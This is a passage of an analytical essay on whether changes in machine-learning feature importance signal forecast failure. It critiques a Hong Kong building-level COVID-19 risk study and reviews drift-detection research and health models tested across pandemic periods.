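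In wave 5, the median building in every district had more than 105 cases, the cutoff for high risk, so most buildings were high-risk and the network had to identify the minority with unusually few cases. In District A, the cutoff was about one standard deviation below the average of 223 cases. The buildings below it were probably small.

Leung and colleagues describe the early task as classifying whether a building "would have gotten its first case" and the later one as finding buildings with a cluster of 105 or more. They treat this difference as part of how the epidemic changed, but changing the outcome being predicted could by itself alter the ranking of predictors.

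In German nursing homes, the predictors of a first case differed from the predictors of a large outbreak, even within a single wave. Preuß, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 in German Nursing Homes*, fitted one model to whether a home had any cases and another to the number of cases in homes that had at least one. Among the 385 homes surveyed in the second wave, the odds of any infection among residents were 60% lower in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones, but ownership had no significant effect on the number of cases once the virus was inside. Homes that had trouble carrying out rapid tests were also more likely to have an outbreak, but not a significantly larger one. The second model covered fewer homes, so it may have missed some effects.

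The cutoffs make the comparison even harder. Leung and colleagues chose them to maximise performance in training, so the definition of "high-risk" depended partly on which features were available. If building size separated the towers especially well at 105 cases, this procedure would favour 105 as the cutoff, and size would rank highly. A cutoff of 50 or 250 might have produced a different ranking.

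### More residents, more cases

The number of cases in a building also depends on how many people live there. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* gives citywide totals of 1.6 reported cases per 1,000 people in waves 1–4 and 162 per 1,000 in wave 5, up to May 2022. Suppose that every resident faced exactly that risk, independently of everyone else, so that nothing about a building mattered except its headcount. A building with $n$ residents would then expect $0.0016n$ cases in the early waves. Its chance of having at least one, using the Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare, independent events), would be

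$$P(\text{at least one case}) = 1 - e^{-0.0016n}.$$

The same model gives the chance of at least 105 cases in wave 5, when the expected number is $0.162n$.

| Residents | Expected cases, waves 1–4 | Chance of at least 1 | Expected cases, wave 5 | Chance of at least 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 0.5 | 41% | 53 | almost 0% |
| 650 | 1.0 | 65% | 105 | about 50% |
| 1,300 | 2.1 | 88% | 211 | almost 100% |

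Both cutoffs happen to match the expected number of cases in a building of about 650 people. In the early waves, a building of about 325 people still has a 41% chance of being high-risk, and one of about 1,300 has a 12% chance of not being high-risk. In wave 5, the number of residents almost completely determines whether a building is high-risk. The number of flats therefore becomes a much better predictor in this example, although a building's layout has no effect on infection in either period.

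Real infections cluster in households and estates, so headcount would not sort actual buildings so cleanly. The early networks' AUCs of .87 to .95 are also probably higher than headcount and chance alone would produce, which suggests that those networks picked up something else, such as real differences in risk or features shared by buildings on the same estate.

The wave 5 ranking nevertheless looks as one would expect if it mostly reflected building size. Its top six features all tend to be higher in bigger buildings: flats, flats per floor, floors, corridors, non-working population and lifts. Leung and colleagues call the non-working population a proportion in their discussion, but they report it as a headcount in their data summary, with an average of 901 in District A. These six features and the working population, another headcount, received 315 of the 630 points in wave 5, compared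 with 90 in waves 1–4. Flats and non-working population, the two that scored well in both periods, are close to direct measures of how many people live in a building.

The direction the building faces does not fit this pattern. Its score went from 0 points to 28, and it has no obvious connection with size. Leung and colleagues relate it to access to light, but their data summary has no figures on orientation for District C, where the feature still ranked twentieth.

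Studies of care homes suggest that the importance of size depends on whether researchers count outbreaks or infections per resident. *Analysis of the impact of COVID-19 on Scotland's care-homes* used the same outcome, whether a home had an outbreak, in three successive periods, and found an association with size in each. After adjustment for other features, the odds of an outbreak were 49.6, 10.6 and 17.4 times as high in homes with at least 80 places as in those with fewer than 20. *Risk Factors Associated with Nursing Home COVID-19 Outbreaks* instead compared the share of residents infected in 57 homes in the Italian province of Trento, and found no significant association with size.

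Preuß and colleagues tested directly whether the number of residents in a home affected each resident's own risk of infection. If each of $n$ residents has the same independent probability $p$ of infection, the chance that a home has no cases is $(1-p)^n$. The logarithm of this chance, $n\log(1-p)$, is a straight line when plotted against $n$. Their data were consistent with a straight line, so they found no sign that living in a larger home increased that risk. The same plot for the Hong Kong towers in waves 1–4 would need only the number of residents in each building and whether it had a case.

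Rates per resident can also mislead when a building is small. *COVID-19 outbreaks in care homes* (Carey, O'Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that in English homes with ten or fewer beds, 42% of residents were already positive when staff detected an Omicron outbreak, compared with 3% in homes with 25 to 49 beds. Carey and colleagues attribute the gap to rapid spread among people who share kitchens and living rooms. Some of it may simply reflect the number of residents, since two cases are 40% of a home with five residents but 5% of a home with forty. The Hong Kong towers are far larger, but in the early waves one case more or less would still have changed a building's rate substantially.

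Other evidence suggests that income still mattered across the city in wave 5, despite the zero in the ranking table. *Resurgence of Omicron BA.2 in SARS-CoV-2 infection-naive Hong Kong* compared the city's 18 districts from January to March 2022 and found lower infection rates where median income was higher. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. The correlation with population density was weaker, at 0.48. The district pattern may not hold among public housing blocks, whose tenants probably differ less in income.

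### How stable the ranks are

Some of the movement in the table comes from features that measure nearly the same thing. The lower quartile of working hours for all workers fell from 32 points to 0, but the lower quartile excluding foreign domestic helpers rose from 3 to 6, and the upper quartile for all workers rose from 0 to 9. When several features carry similar information, a network can use any of them, and small differences in training may determine which one ranks highly.

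Adding up the points for related features reduces this problem. The total for working hours fell from 64 points to 15, and the total for income fell from 87 to 19. Swaps between similar features therefore explain some of the zeros, but not the overall decline of work and income as predictors.

The top-20 rule also exaggerates small changes. A feature that slips from twentieth place to twenty-first gets the same zero as one that drops to the bottom. Leung and colleagues do not report the Shapley values, so readers cannot tell whether the number of floors, which scored 0 points in waves 1–4, narrowly missed the list in each district or contributed nothing.

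District C counts as much toward the totals as District A, though it has only about a fifth as many buildings. Its median building had no cases in waves 1–4, so at most 19 of its 39 buildings can have been high-risk. The share of residents under 15 ranked first in District C, which gave that feature 20 of its 24 points. It ranked seventeenth in District A and did not make the list in District B. A few infections in different towers could have changed the District C ranking.

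The districts' lists also differed so much in the early waves that they make a poor baseline. In waves 1–4, two districts shared an average of 4.7 of their top 20 features. A single district's lists from waves 1–4 and wave 5 shared an average of 4.3, so the early lists differed between districts about as much as a district's own list changed by wave 5. The wave 5 lists were more consistent, with an average of ten features shared between districts. Leung and colleagues note that the early rankings varied, but they give no ranges for the ranks.

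### Analyses that would separate the explanations

The ranking table shows that, in each district, two networks trained on different outcomes relied on different features. How much of this difference came from the virus, the outcome or chance is unknown, but the same data could help separate these three factors.

If contact inside buildings drove infections in wave 5, towers with more floors and lifts should have had more cases *per resident*. If the ranking reflects headcount, they should have had more cases in total but no higher rate. Researchers could test this by fitting the same model to both periods:

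$$\log(\text{expected cases}) = \log(\text{residents}) + a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots$$

The first term makes expected cases rise in proportion to the number of residents. The coefficient $b_1$ on a feature $x_1$, such as the number of floors, then measures only what that feature adds to each resident's risk. With so few cases, the early estimates would be uncertain, but they would describe the same outcome as the later ones.

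Another test would change only the outcome the network predicts, keeping the virus, the rules and the level of vaccination as they were in wave 5. Researchers could keep a random 1% of wave 5 cases, which would bring the total down to roughly the level of the early waves, then label a building high-risk if it had any cases left and retrain the network. They would repeat this with many random selections. If floors and lifts no longer ranked high, the change of outcome would be enough to explain much of their rise. If they still ranked high, Leung and colleagues' explanation would be stronger.

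Both comparisons need a measure of how much the ranks vary by chance. Researchers could retrain each network many times, from different random starting weights and on random resamples of whole estates, and report each feature's range of ranks. If the number of floors ranked between second and eighth in nearly every wave 5 run and below thirtieth in nearly every early-wave run, chance would be an unlikely explanation for its rise from 0 to 46 points. The rise would be weak evidence of any change if the two ranges overlapped widely.

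## Whether a change in feature importance means forecasts will fail

Even if the change in the Hong Kong rankings was real, it does not show that a network trained on the early waves would have failed in wave 5. A feature's importance and the model's error can each change without the other, as a linear model with one or two features shows.

### Four changes in a linear model

A common importance score is the average size of a feature's Shapley values over many predictions, ignoring their sign. In a linear model each value is the coefficient $\beta_j$ times the feature's distance from its mean, so for a normally distributed feature with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ the score works out as

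$$\text{importance}_j = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j \approx 0.80\,|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j.$$

In the first section's example, the model forecasts $\hat{y} = x$ and the outcome is $y = x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The importance of $x$ is therefore 0.80, and the mean squared error equals the noise variance.

Suppose the standard deviation of $x$ doubles but its relation to the outcome stays the same. The importance of $x$ doubles to 1.60, but the error stays at 0.25 because the model's slope is still correct. Someone who took the doubled importance as a sign that forecasts would fail might replace a model that was still just as accurate.

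If every outcome rises by 2 instead, the frozen model's forecasts are too low by 2 on average, and its error rises to 2² + 0.25 = 4.25. Refitting the model corrects the error by adding 2 to its constant term. The slope is 1 before and after refitting, so the importance of $x$ stays at 0.80. Economists call this kind of shift a location break. Rossi's (2021) survey of economic forecasting, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, cites Clements and Hendry's argument that such breaks harm forecasts more than any other kind.

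A feature's importance can also change even if conditions stay the same. Suppose a model of electricity use includes temperature readings from two neighbouring weather stations, and the readings have a correlation of 0.995. The first fit gives them slopes of 0.9 and 0.1, and a later fit gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Their importance scores change from 0.72 and 0.08 to 0.08 and 0.72, but the two models' predictions typically differ by only 0.08. With 100 training records, the standard error of each slope is about 0.5, so a swap of this size could easily happen by chance. A version of the Shapley value that accounts for the correlation would give each station about 0.40 in both fits.

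In the last change, the slope falls from 1 to 0.2, as in the first section, and this raises the frozen model's error to 0.89. The frozen model still has a slope of 1, so the importance of $x$ stays at 0.80 and would fall to 0.16 only if the model were refitted.

| Change | Importance, frozen model | Importance, refitted model | Error of frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
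| Spread of $x$ doubles | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| Every outcome rises by 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.25 |
| Two similar features swap weight | 0.72 and 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Slope falls to 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

The frozen model's scores depend only on the model and the new inputs, not on the new outcomes. The same is true of any frozen model whose scores measure contributions to its predictions. In a pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so the analyst cannot detect the shift from these scores, even with more records.

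Refitting a model can reveal a change in a feature's effect, but it requires outcomes from after the change. By the time an analyst has enough of them, the frozen model's error can be measured too. The refitted scores then help to diagnose what went wrong, here by pointing to $x$ as the feature whose effect weakened, but they come too late to give much advance warning. The Hong Kong rankings for wave 5 have this limitation because they come from networks trained on wave 5 cases.

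A concept shift changes scores that measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, even when the model is frozen. Before the slope changed, using $x$ cut the error from 1.25 to 0.25, a contribution of 1.00. Afterwards, it raised the error from 0.29 to 0.89, a contribution of −0.60. But calculating these scores after the shift also requires the new outcomes.

Refitted importance can also miss a concept shift, because it doesn't measure the direction of an effect. If the slope changed from 1 to −1, $x$ would still have an importance of 0.80 in the refitted model, but the frozen model's error would rise to 4.25. Zhang and colleagues found a reversal like this in the effect of neighbourhood income in Hong Kong's early waves.

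### When a model's parameters change

Economists face a similar problem when they test whether a model's coefficients have changed. Rossi argues that such a break is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change in forecast performance. In her first example the outcome follows

$$y_t = \beta_t x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

but the forecaster treats it as unpredictable and always forecasts zero. The expected squared error of the next forecast is

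$$\sigma^2_{\varepsilon,t+1} + \beta^2_{t+1}\,\sigma^2_{X,t},$$

the variance of the noise plus the squared slope times the variance of $x$. If the slope falls from 1 to 0.2 while the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 1.21, the error is 1.25 both before and after. The break is real, but performance does not change.

Her third example keeps the coefficients constant and changes the variance of $x$. When the standard deviation of $x$ doubles, the error of the zero forecast rises from 1.25 to 4.25. The correct model's error stays at 0.25, so its advantage over the zero forecast grows along with the importance of $x$.

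Both examples concern a forecaster who ignores $x$, but the argument also holds for one who uses it. The frozen model with slope 1 has an error of $(\beta - 1)^2\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If the true slope falls to 0.6 and the noise variance falls to 0.09, the error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, the same as before the change. If the slope stays at 1 and the noise variance rises to 0.89, the error rises to 0.89, but the importance of $x$ does not change, whether it is measured on the frozen model or a refitted one.

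Exact cancellation would require a coincidence, so the first example shows what is possible rather than common. The error can change while the coefficients stay constant without any such coincidence. Rossi concludes that anyone interested in forecast performance should test the forecasts period by period rather than look for breaks in the parameters. Her advice also applies to feature importance in a linear model, where importance is a coefficient multiplied by a measure of spread.

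### Monitoring importance while a model is in use

The case for monitoring feature importance is that outcomes often arrive late. A lender has a borrower's application at once but may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that monitoring the inputs gives a nearly immediate signal of covariate shift. It also notes that this method gives no signal when only the relation between inputs and outcome changes, and that some of the shifts it detects are harmless. Importance scores from a frozen model could help with the harmless shifts, because they give more weight to changes in the features the model uses.

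Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tried this with records from Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained a model on 40,309 emergency attendances from before the pandemic to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then left the model unchanged. Its AUC was 0.856 on later attendances before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and 0.826 on the 4,726 attendances from then to the end of April. For each patient, they converted the absolute Shapley values into shares that sum to one, then tracked each feature's average share week by week.

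Respiration rate and mode of arrival became more important around the start of the pandemic, while the recorded complaint became less important. Feature importance was already changing in the first weeks of March, but the AUC had not measurably fallen. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest that tracking feature importance could prompt retraining before accuracy falls.

The study's results include a likely false alarm. Respiration rate also gained importance from December 2019, perhaps because of the flu season, but the model's accuracy stayed stable until the pandemic. The study used past data from one hospital and set no threshold for raising an alarm, so it does not show how often such an alarm would be right.

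Because the model was frozen, the changes in feature importance came from the inputs. Fewer patients walked in, and staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of those who came. The hospital's system had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". A hospital would want to know about these changes even if they didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

Duckworth and colleagues also propose that a fall in accuracy without a significant change in the Shapley values indicates concept drift. The slope example fits this rule, but applying the rule requires known outcomes, and there are exceptions. If a model ignores a feature that affects the outcome, a shift in that feature can increase the model's error without changing any importance score, even though the relation between features and outcome has not changed. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that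 their method can formally detect only changes in the inputs.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a detector. The detector calculates the frozen model's Shapley values for held-out old records and for new ones, then trains a second model to distinguish the two groups using only those values. An AUC near 0.5 means the second model can't separate them, so the features are influencing predictions much as before. If it can separate them, its coefficients show which features' influence has changed.

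The detector has advantages over checking each input separately. In one experiment on artificial data, the outcome depended on the product of two features, and only the correlation between them changed, from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests of the two features found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but their Shapley values had clearly changed. In another experiment, a feature unrelated to the outcome shifted by one standard deviation. The input test flagged the shift, while the Shapley values correctly showed no change in the model's behaviour.

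The detector can raise an alarm even when forecasts remain accurate. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the outcome is the sum of two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. When the features swap ranges, the Shapley values of both change, but a linear model that has learned to add the two features is exactly as accurate as before. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect concept shift, because doing so would require labelled outcomes.

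Later studies disagree about how well Shapley values detect even covariate shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that explanation shift detected changes in the inputs better than the best competing methods. But in one experiment in *FMMO* (2026), the top five features and their average Shapley values stayed the same under a covariate shift that another detector caught. The studies may disagree partly because averages and rankings discard much of the information that Mougan and colleagues' detector uses.

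A covariate shift can also be harmless in real data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud dataset over several periods and found clear shifts in the inputs, but no statistically significant loss of accuracy in a model trained on the first period. The study checked for concept shift by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones, with and without the fraud labels. If the relation between inputs and fraud had changed, adding the labels should have improved the classifier, but it did not. This check is more direct than comparing importance scores, though it also requires outcome data.

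In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to a Western Australian hospital from 2016 and 2017, froze it, and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The mix of presenting complaints shifted strongly in all but one quarter. The model's AUC averaged 0.875 on the later visits, slightly above the 0.860 on its training data, but its forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.42 a day, compared with 0.04 in training.

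The training figure overstates the model's accuracy, since the model had learned from those visits. Even so, versions retrained every three or six months were off by only 4 to 4.5 beds. The pattern resembles the example in which every outcome rises by 2, where the forecasts still rank cases correctly but are at the wrong level. Williams and colleagues report feature importance only for a retrained model, pooled over all six years, so we cannot tell from their scores whether importance would have given any warning.

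*DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, makes a stronger case for using feature importance to diagnose drift. It reports that changes in Shapley values identify the causes of drift and guide repairs better than forecast errors alone. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace a change in a model's average prediction, such as a rise in loan approvals, to changes in particular groups of applicants. This explains why the predictions changed, but the change may have been correct.

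### Dividing lost accuracy between kinds of shift

Once outcomes are available, an analyst can calculate how much of a change in error comes from each kind of shift. Let $R_{\text{old}}(x)$ be a frozen model's expected error for inputs $x$ under the old relation, and $R_{\text{new}}(x)$ its expected error under the new one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide the total change $\Delta$ as

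$$\Delta = \underbrace{E_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{old}}] - E_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{concept shift}},$$

where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are averages over the old and new inputs. The formula changes the inputs first and the relation second.

When the inputs and the slope both change, the share of the added error attributed to each depends on which is changed first. Suppose the standard deviation of $x$ doubles and the slope falls to 0.2. The frozen model's error rises from 0.25 to 0.8² × 4 + 0.25 = 2.81, an increase of 2.56. The formula changes the inputs first, which adds nothing, so it attributes the whole increase to concept shift. If the slope changed first, it would add 0.64, and the wider spread of $x$ would then add 1.92.

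*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies Shapley values to changes in distribution instead of features. It assigns each change its average effect on performance over all the orders in which the changes can be introduced. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new relations between inputs and outcomes only on inputs that occur often in both periods, because data from one period provide little information about inputs that rarely occur in it. They attribute the rest of the change in performance to covariate shift.

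| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs first (Singh and colleagues) | 0 | 2.56 |
| Average over both orders (*Why did the Model Fail?*) | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| Comparison on shared inputs (Cai and colleagues) | about 1.68 | about 0.88 |

All three methods divide the same increase correctly by their own definitions. So when the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together, whether "most" of a loss came from concept shift depends on the method used.

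Separating covariate shift from concept shift is still useful for choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the loss to concept shift. Marylanders have more education on average, so people who looked alike in the remaining data had different chances of being employed in the two states. When the team added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. So whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift can depend on which features someone recorded.

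Singh and colleagues then looked for the groups of people and the features that accounted for a loss in accuracy. A model that predicted unplanned readmissions lost 6.1% in accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with low incomes or no insurance. Their tests flagged the number of earlier emergency visits under both kinds of shift, which can be a sign that the feature's definition has changed. The two hospitals had extracted it differently. After the team corrected this, they no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any group.

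Both examples compare places, but the same methods apply to changes over time. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests for credit scores that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It checks first for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself, though the remainder could also include anything the earlier steps failed to measure.

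Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, may be common. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined naturally occurring shifts in five collections of tabular data and found that concept shift was the most prevalent kind. A frozen model's importance scores can miss it entirely.

An analyst can detect a concept shift sooner with a method that needs fewer new outcomes. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, report that their method, which looks for a small set of features behind the change, needs few records from the new conditions. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a concept shift affected only a small group with extreme values of one feature. With 8,000 records each from the old and new conditions, their test detected the shift in 56% of runs, compared with 26%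 and 6% for two older tests.

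## Health models carried from one period into another

Two COVID-19 studies, one from Brazil and one from the United States, trained models on data from one period and tested them unchanged on data from a later one. The Hong Kong housing study did not include this test. Three similar studies instead measured the number of alerts a model raised, its accuracy within a single wave, or its accuracy after further training.

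### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

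Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan's health system and three others from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied the same alert threshold throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' records by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
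|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase in the share of patients who set off alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the usual 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual or ill in a different way.

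Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether those alerts were right. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the Michigan alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. They write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be a concept shift, because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection might now mean COVID-19. They also mention a change in patients' demographics, which on its own would be a covariate shift. They give no error rates that would show how much either change mattered.

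Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the coronavirus can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of COVID-positive stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. An alert for such a patient is correct unless the model is meant to find only bacterial sepsis. Even a correct alert might not have helped much, because many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infections.

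The model was also inaccurate before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a University of Michigan test on almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. The article connects these errors with the pandemic, but the stays came before it. Nobody has published a figure for $\Delta$, the error that the change in conditions added.

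Counting alerts is still useful because a hospital can do it the same day, while confirming sepsis cases takes longer. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* recommends watching for jumps in the number of alerts, to protect overworked staff and to prompt a check on accuracy.

Health models can also fail when patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to the letter describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and became less accurate when the hospital replaced its records software. The new software recorded the same measurements in a slightly different form, and the model worked with both systems once researchers adjusted its inputs. The supplement also describes Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States. It relied heavily on the usual winter pattern and missed the H1N1 flu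 pandemic, which did not follow the seasons.

### Brazil, year by year

In *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested models on the year that supplied their training data and on every later year. The data were surveillance records from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo for 2020 to 2022. One set of models used 1,061,709 records to predict whether a person was infected, and another used 298,292 to predict whether a patient would die. Both sets used 20 features, including age, symptoms and existing illnesses.

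For each task, they trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Training year | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, logistic regression | 2020 | .641 | .621 | .648 |
| | 2021 | | .634 | .604 |
| | 2022 | | | .675 |
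| Infection, random forest | 2020 | .604 | .570 | .576 |
| | 2021 | | .594 | .570 |
| | 2022 | | | .650 |
| Death, logistic regression | 2020 | .957 | .945 | .949 |
| | 2021 | | .949 | .951 |
| | 2022 | | | .952 |
| Death, random forest | 2020 | .952 | .937 | .940 |
| | 2021 | | .937 | .939 |
| | 2022 | | | .941 |

Chen and colleagues measure the loss in accuracy by comparing a frozen model with one trained on the test year. For infection, the frozen models' accuracy was lower by an average of 2.6 percentage points for logistic regression and 4.4 for the random forest. For death, the losses were 1.4 and 1.0 points. They conclude that the gap in time harmed the infection models but had little effect on the mortality models.

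Each row shows whether a model did as well later as its first test had suggested. The logistic regression for infection trained on 2020 data did slightly better, with an AUC of .641 in 2020 and .648 in 2022, though a model trained on 2022 data reached .675. Infections may have been easier to recognise in 2022. A logistic regression trained on 2021 data did worse than its first test had suggested, falling from .634 to .604 in a single year.

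The comparison down the columns also relies on 2022 models that nobody could have built in January 2022, because they were trained on a random 70% of that year's records, drawn from all twelve months. Refitting during the year would probably have recovered only part of the difference.

On 2022 data, the logistic regression for infection trained in 2020 was 2.3 points less accurate than the refitted model, while the version trained in 2021 was 4.3 points less accurate, even though it was more recent. How closely the training year resembled 2022 apparently mattered more than how recent it was.

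Chen and colleagues use Shapley values from random forests refitted each year to explain the difference between the two tasks. Hospitalisation, age, respiratory distress and heart disease were the top four features in the mortality models every year. In the infection models, only age, fever and education stayed in the top five. A runny nose entered the top five in 2021 and a sore throat in 2022. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model is robust over time when a fixed set of features dominates its predictions.

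Two tasks are too few to establish that rule, and the infection results do not follow it closely. The frozen 2020 forest lost 5.5 points of accuracy in 2022, although it shared four of its top five features with the 2022 forest, but only 1.7 points in 2021, when it shared three with the 2021 forest. The mortality models also had much stronger predictors from the start, which could explain why both their rankings and their accuracy were steady.

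The share of patients who died fell from 3.32% in 2020 to 0.19% in 2022, a change that would have mattered to a hospital but that the mortality models' steady AUC does not show. Chen and colleagues balanced the data so that half the records in every test were deaths. The effect of the lower death rate can still be calculated from the sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flags) and specificity (the share of survivors that it leaves unflagged) that they report.

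In 2020, the logistic regression had a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 92.4%. Among 100,000 patients with that year's death rate, it would flag about 2,920 who died and 7,390 who survived, so 28% of its warnings would be correct. In 2022, the same frozen model had a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 94.4%. Among 100,000 patients with that year's death rate, it would flag about 150 who died and 5,640 who survived, so only 2.6% of its warnings would be correct. Deaths had become so rare that refitting alone would not solve this problem. A hospital would need to raise the threshold for a warning, which the balanced test does not show.

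### American counties from the first wave to Omicron

*Can past variants of SARS-CoV-2 predict the impact of future variants?* comes closest to the test that the Hong Kong housing data would allow. Smith, Shen and Denton (2025) trained models on American county data from the first 100 days of the epidemic, up to 30 April 2020, and applied them unchanged to the first 100 days of Omicron, from 22 November 2021 to 2 March 2022. The models predicted which of the 3,140 counties would be in the top quarter for cases per resident.

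Smith and colleagues call the first period the Alpha variant, but Chen and colleagues note that Alpha was not discovered until September 2020, so the training data describe the original virus. The gap between the two periods is almost nineteen months and spans several variants and the arrival of vaccines.

The 41 features were county characteristics from before the pandemic, such as population density, ages, commuting times, health insurance and rainfall. Each county had the same values in both periods, so any real loss of accuracy must come from concept shift, as it would for the Hong Kong buildings. The outcome was also more comparable over time than in Hong Kong, where the cutoff for a high-risk building rose from one case to 105. In each period, the quarter of counties that ranked highest counted as high-risk. Reported cases may still have measured different things in the two periods,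 since early tests went mostly to people with symptoms.

Smith and colleagues first tested the models within spring 2020 by five-fold cross-validation across counties. They compared a random forest, a logistic regression that adds features one at a time, and a boosted ranking model designed to get the top of the list right. As simple benchmarks, they ranked counties by population density or by first-wave cases.

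The table also gives precision, the share of a model's highest-ranked counties that were high-risk. Within each fold, this covers the top 100 of about 628 counties. For Omicron, it covers the top 500 of all 3,140, which is also about a sixth. Random guessing would give a precision of 25%.

| Method | AUC, spring 2020 | AUC, Omicron | Precision in top sixth, spring 2020 | Precision in top sixth, Omicron |
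|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | .776 | .583 | 64% | 32% |
| Logistic regression | .697 | .608 | 73% | 33% |
| Boosted ranking | .680 | .595 | 53% | 30% |
| Population density alone | .656 | .588 | 45% | 31% |
| First-wave cases alone | | .555 | | 34% |

The random forest had the best AUC in spring 2020, but under Omicron its AUC was lower than that of population density alone. The logistic regression's list of likely high-risk counties had been right for almost three in four of the counties on it. Under Omicron it was right for one in three, slightly fewer than a list of the counties with the most cases in the first wave.

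Smith and colleagues compare the logistic regression's precision of 73% with 39% for Omicron. This makes the fall look smaller, because the 39% covers only the top 100 counties, about 3% of the total, and precision should be higher on so short a list.

They conclude that the models beat the simple rules a decision maker might otherwise use, because one of the models scored best on each of six of the seven measures. But the best model varies by measure, and a health official in November 2021 would have had to choose one in advance. The logistic regression and the boosted ranking each beat both benchmarks on four of the seven measures, and the random forest did so on two. By the usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, each Omicron AUC has a margin of error of about .02, even if counties are treated as independent. The AUCs of the three models and population density are therefore too close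 to show which was best.

Adding recent data on people's movements, symptoms and case counts improved the AUC. For Omicron, these data came from late January and February 2022, when most of the 100 days had already passed, so this version could not have given a warning before the wave. It also used a statistical method to fill in missing values, because no county had complete data.

### Two Omicron waves with different predictors

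The county study reports feature importance only for spring 2020. Molan, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of COVID-19 variant wave dynamics*, compared feature importance between the Omicron BA.1 and BA.2 waves, which occurred within months of each other. They used a separate random forest for each wave to predict the size of its peak relative to the previous one in 43 countries.

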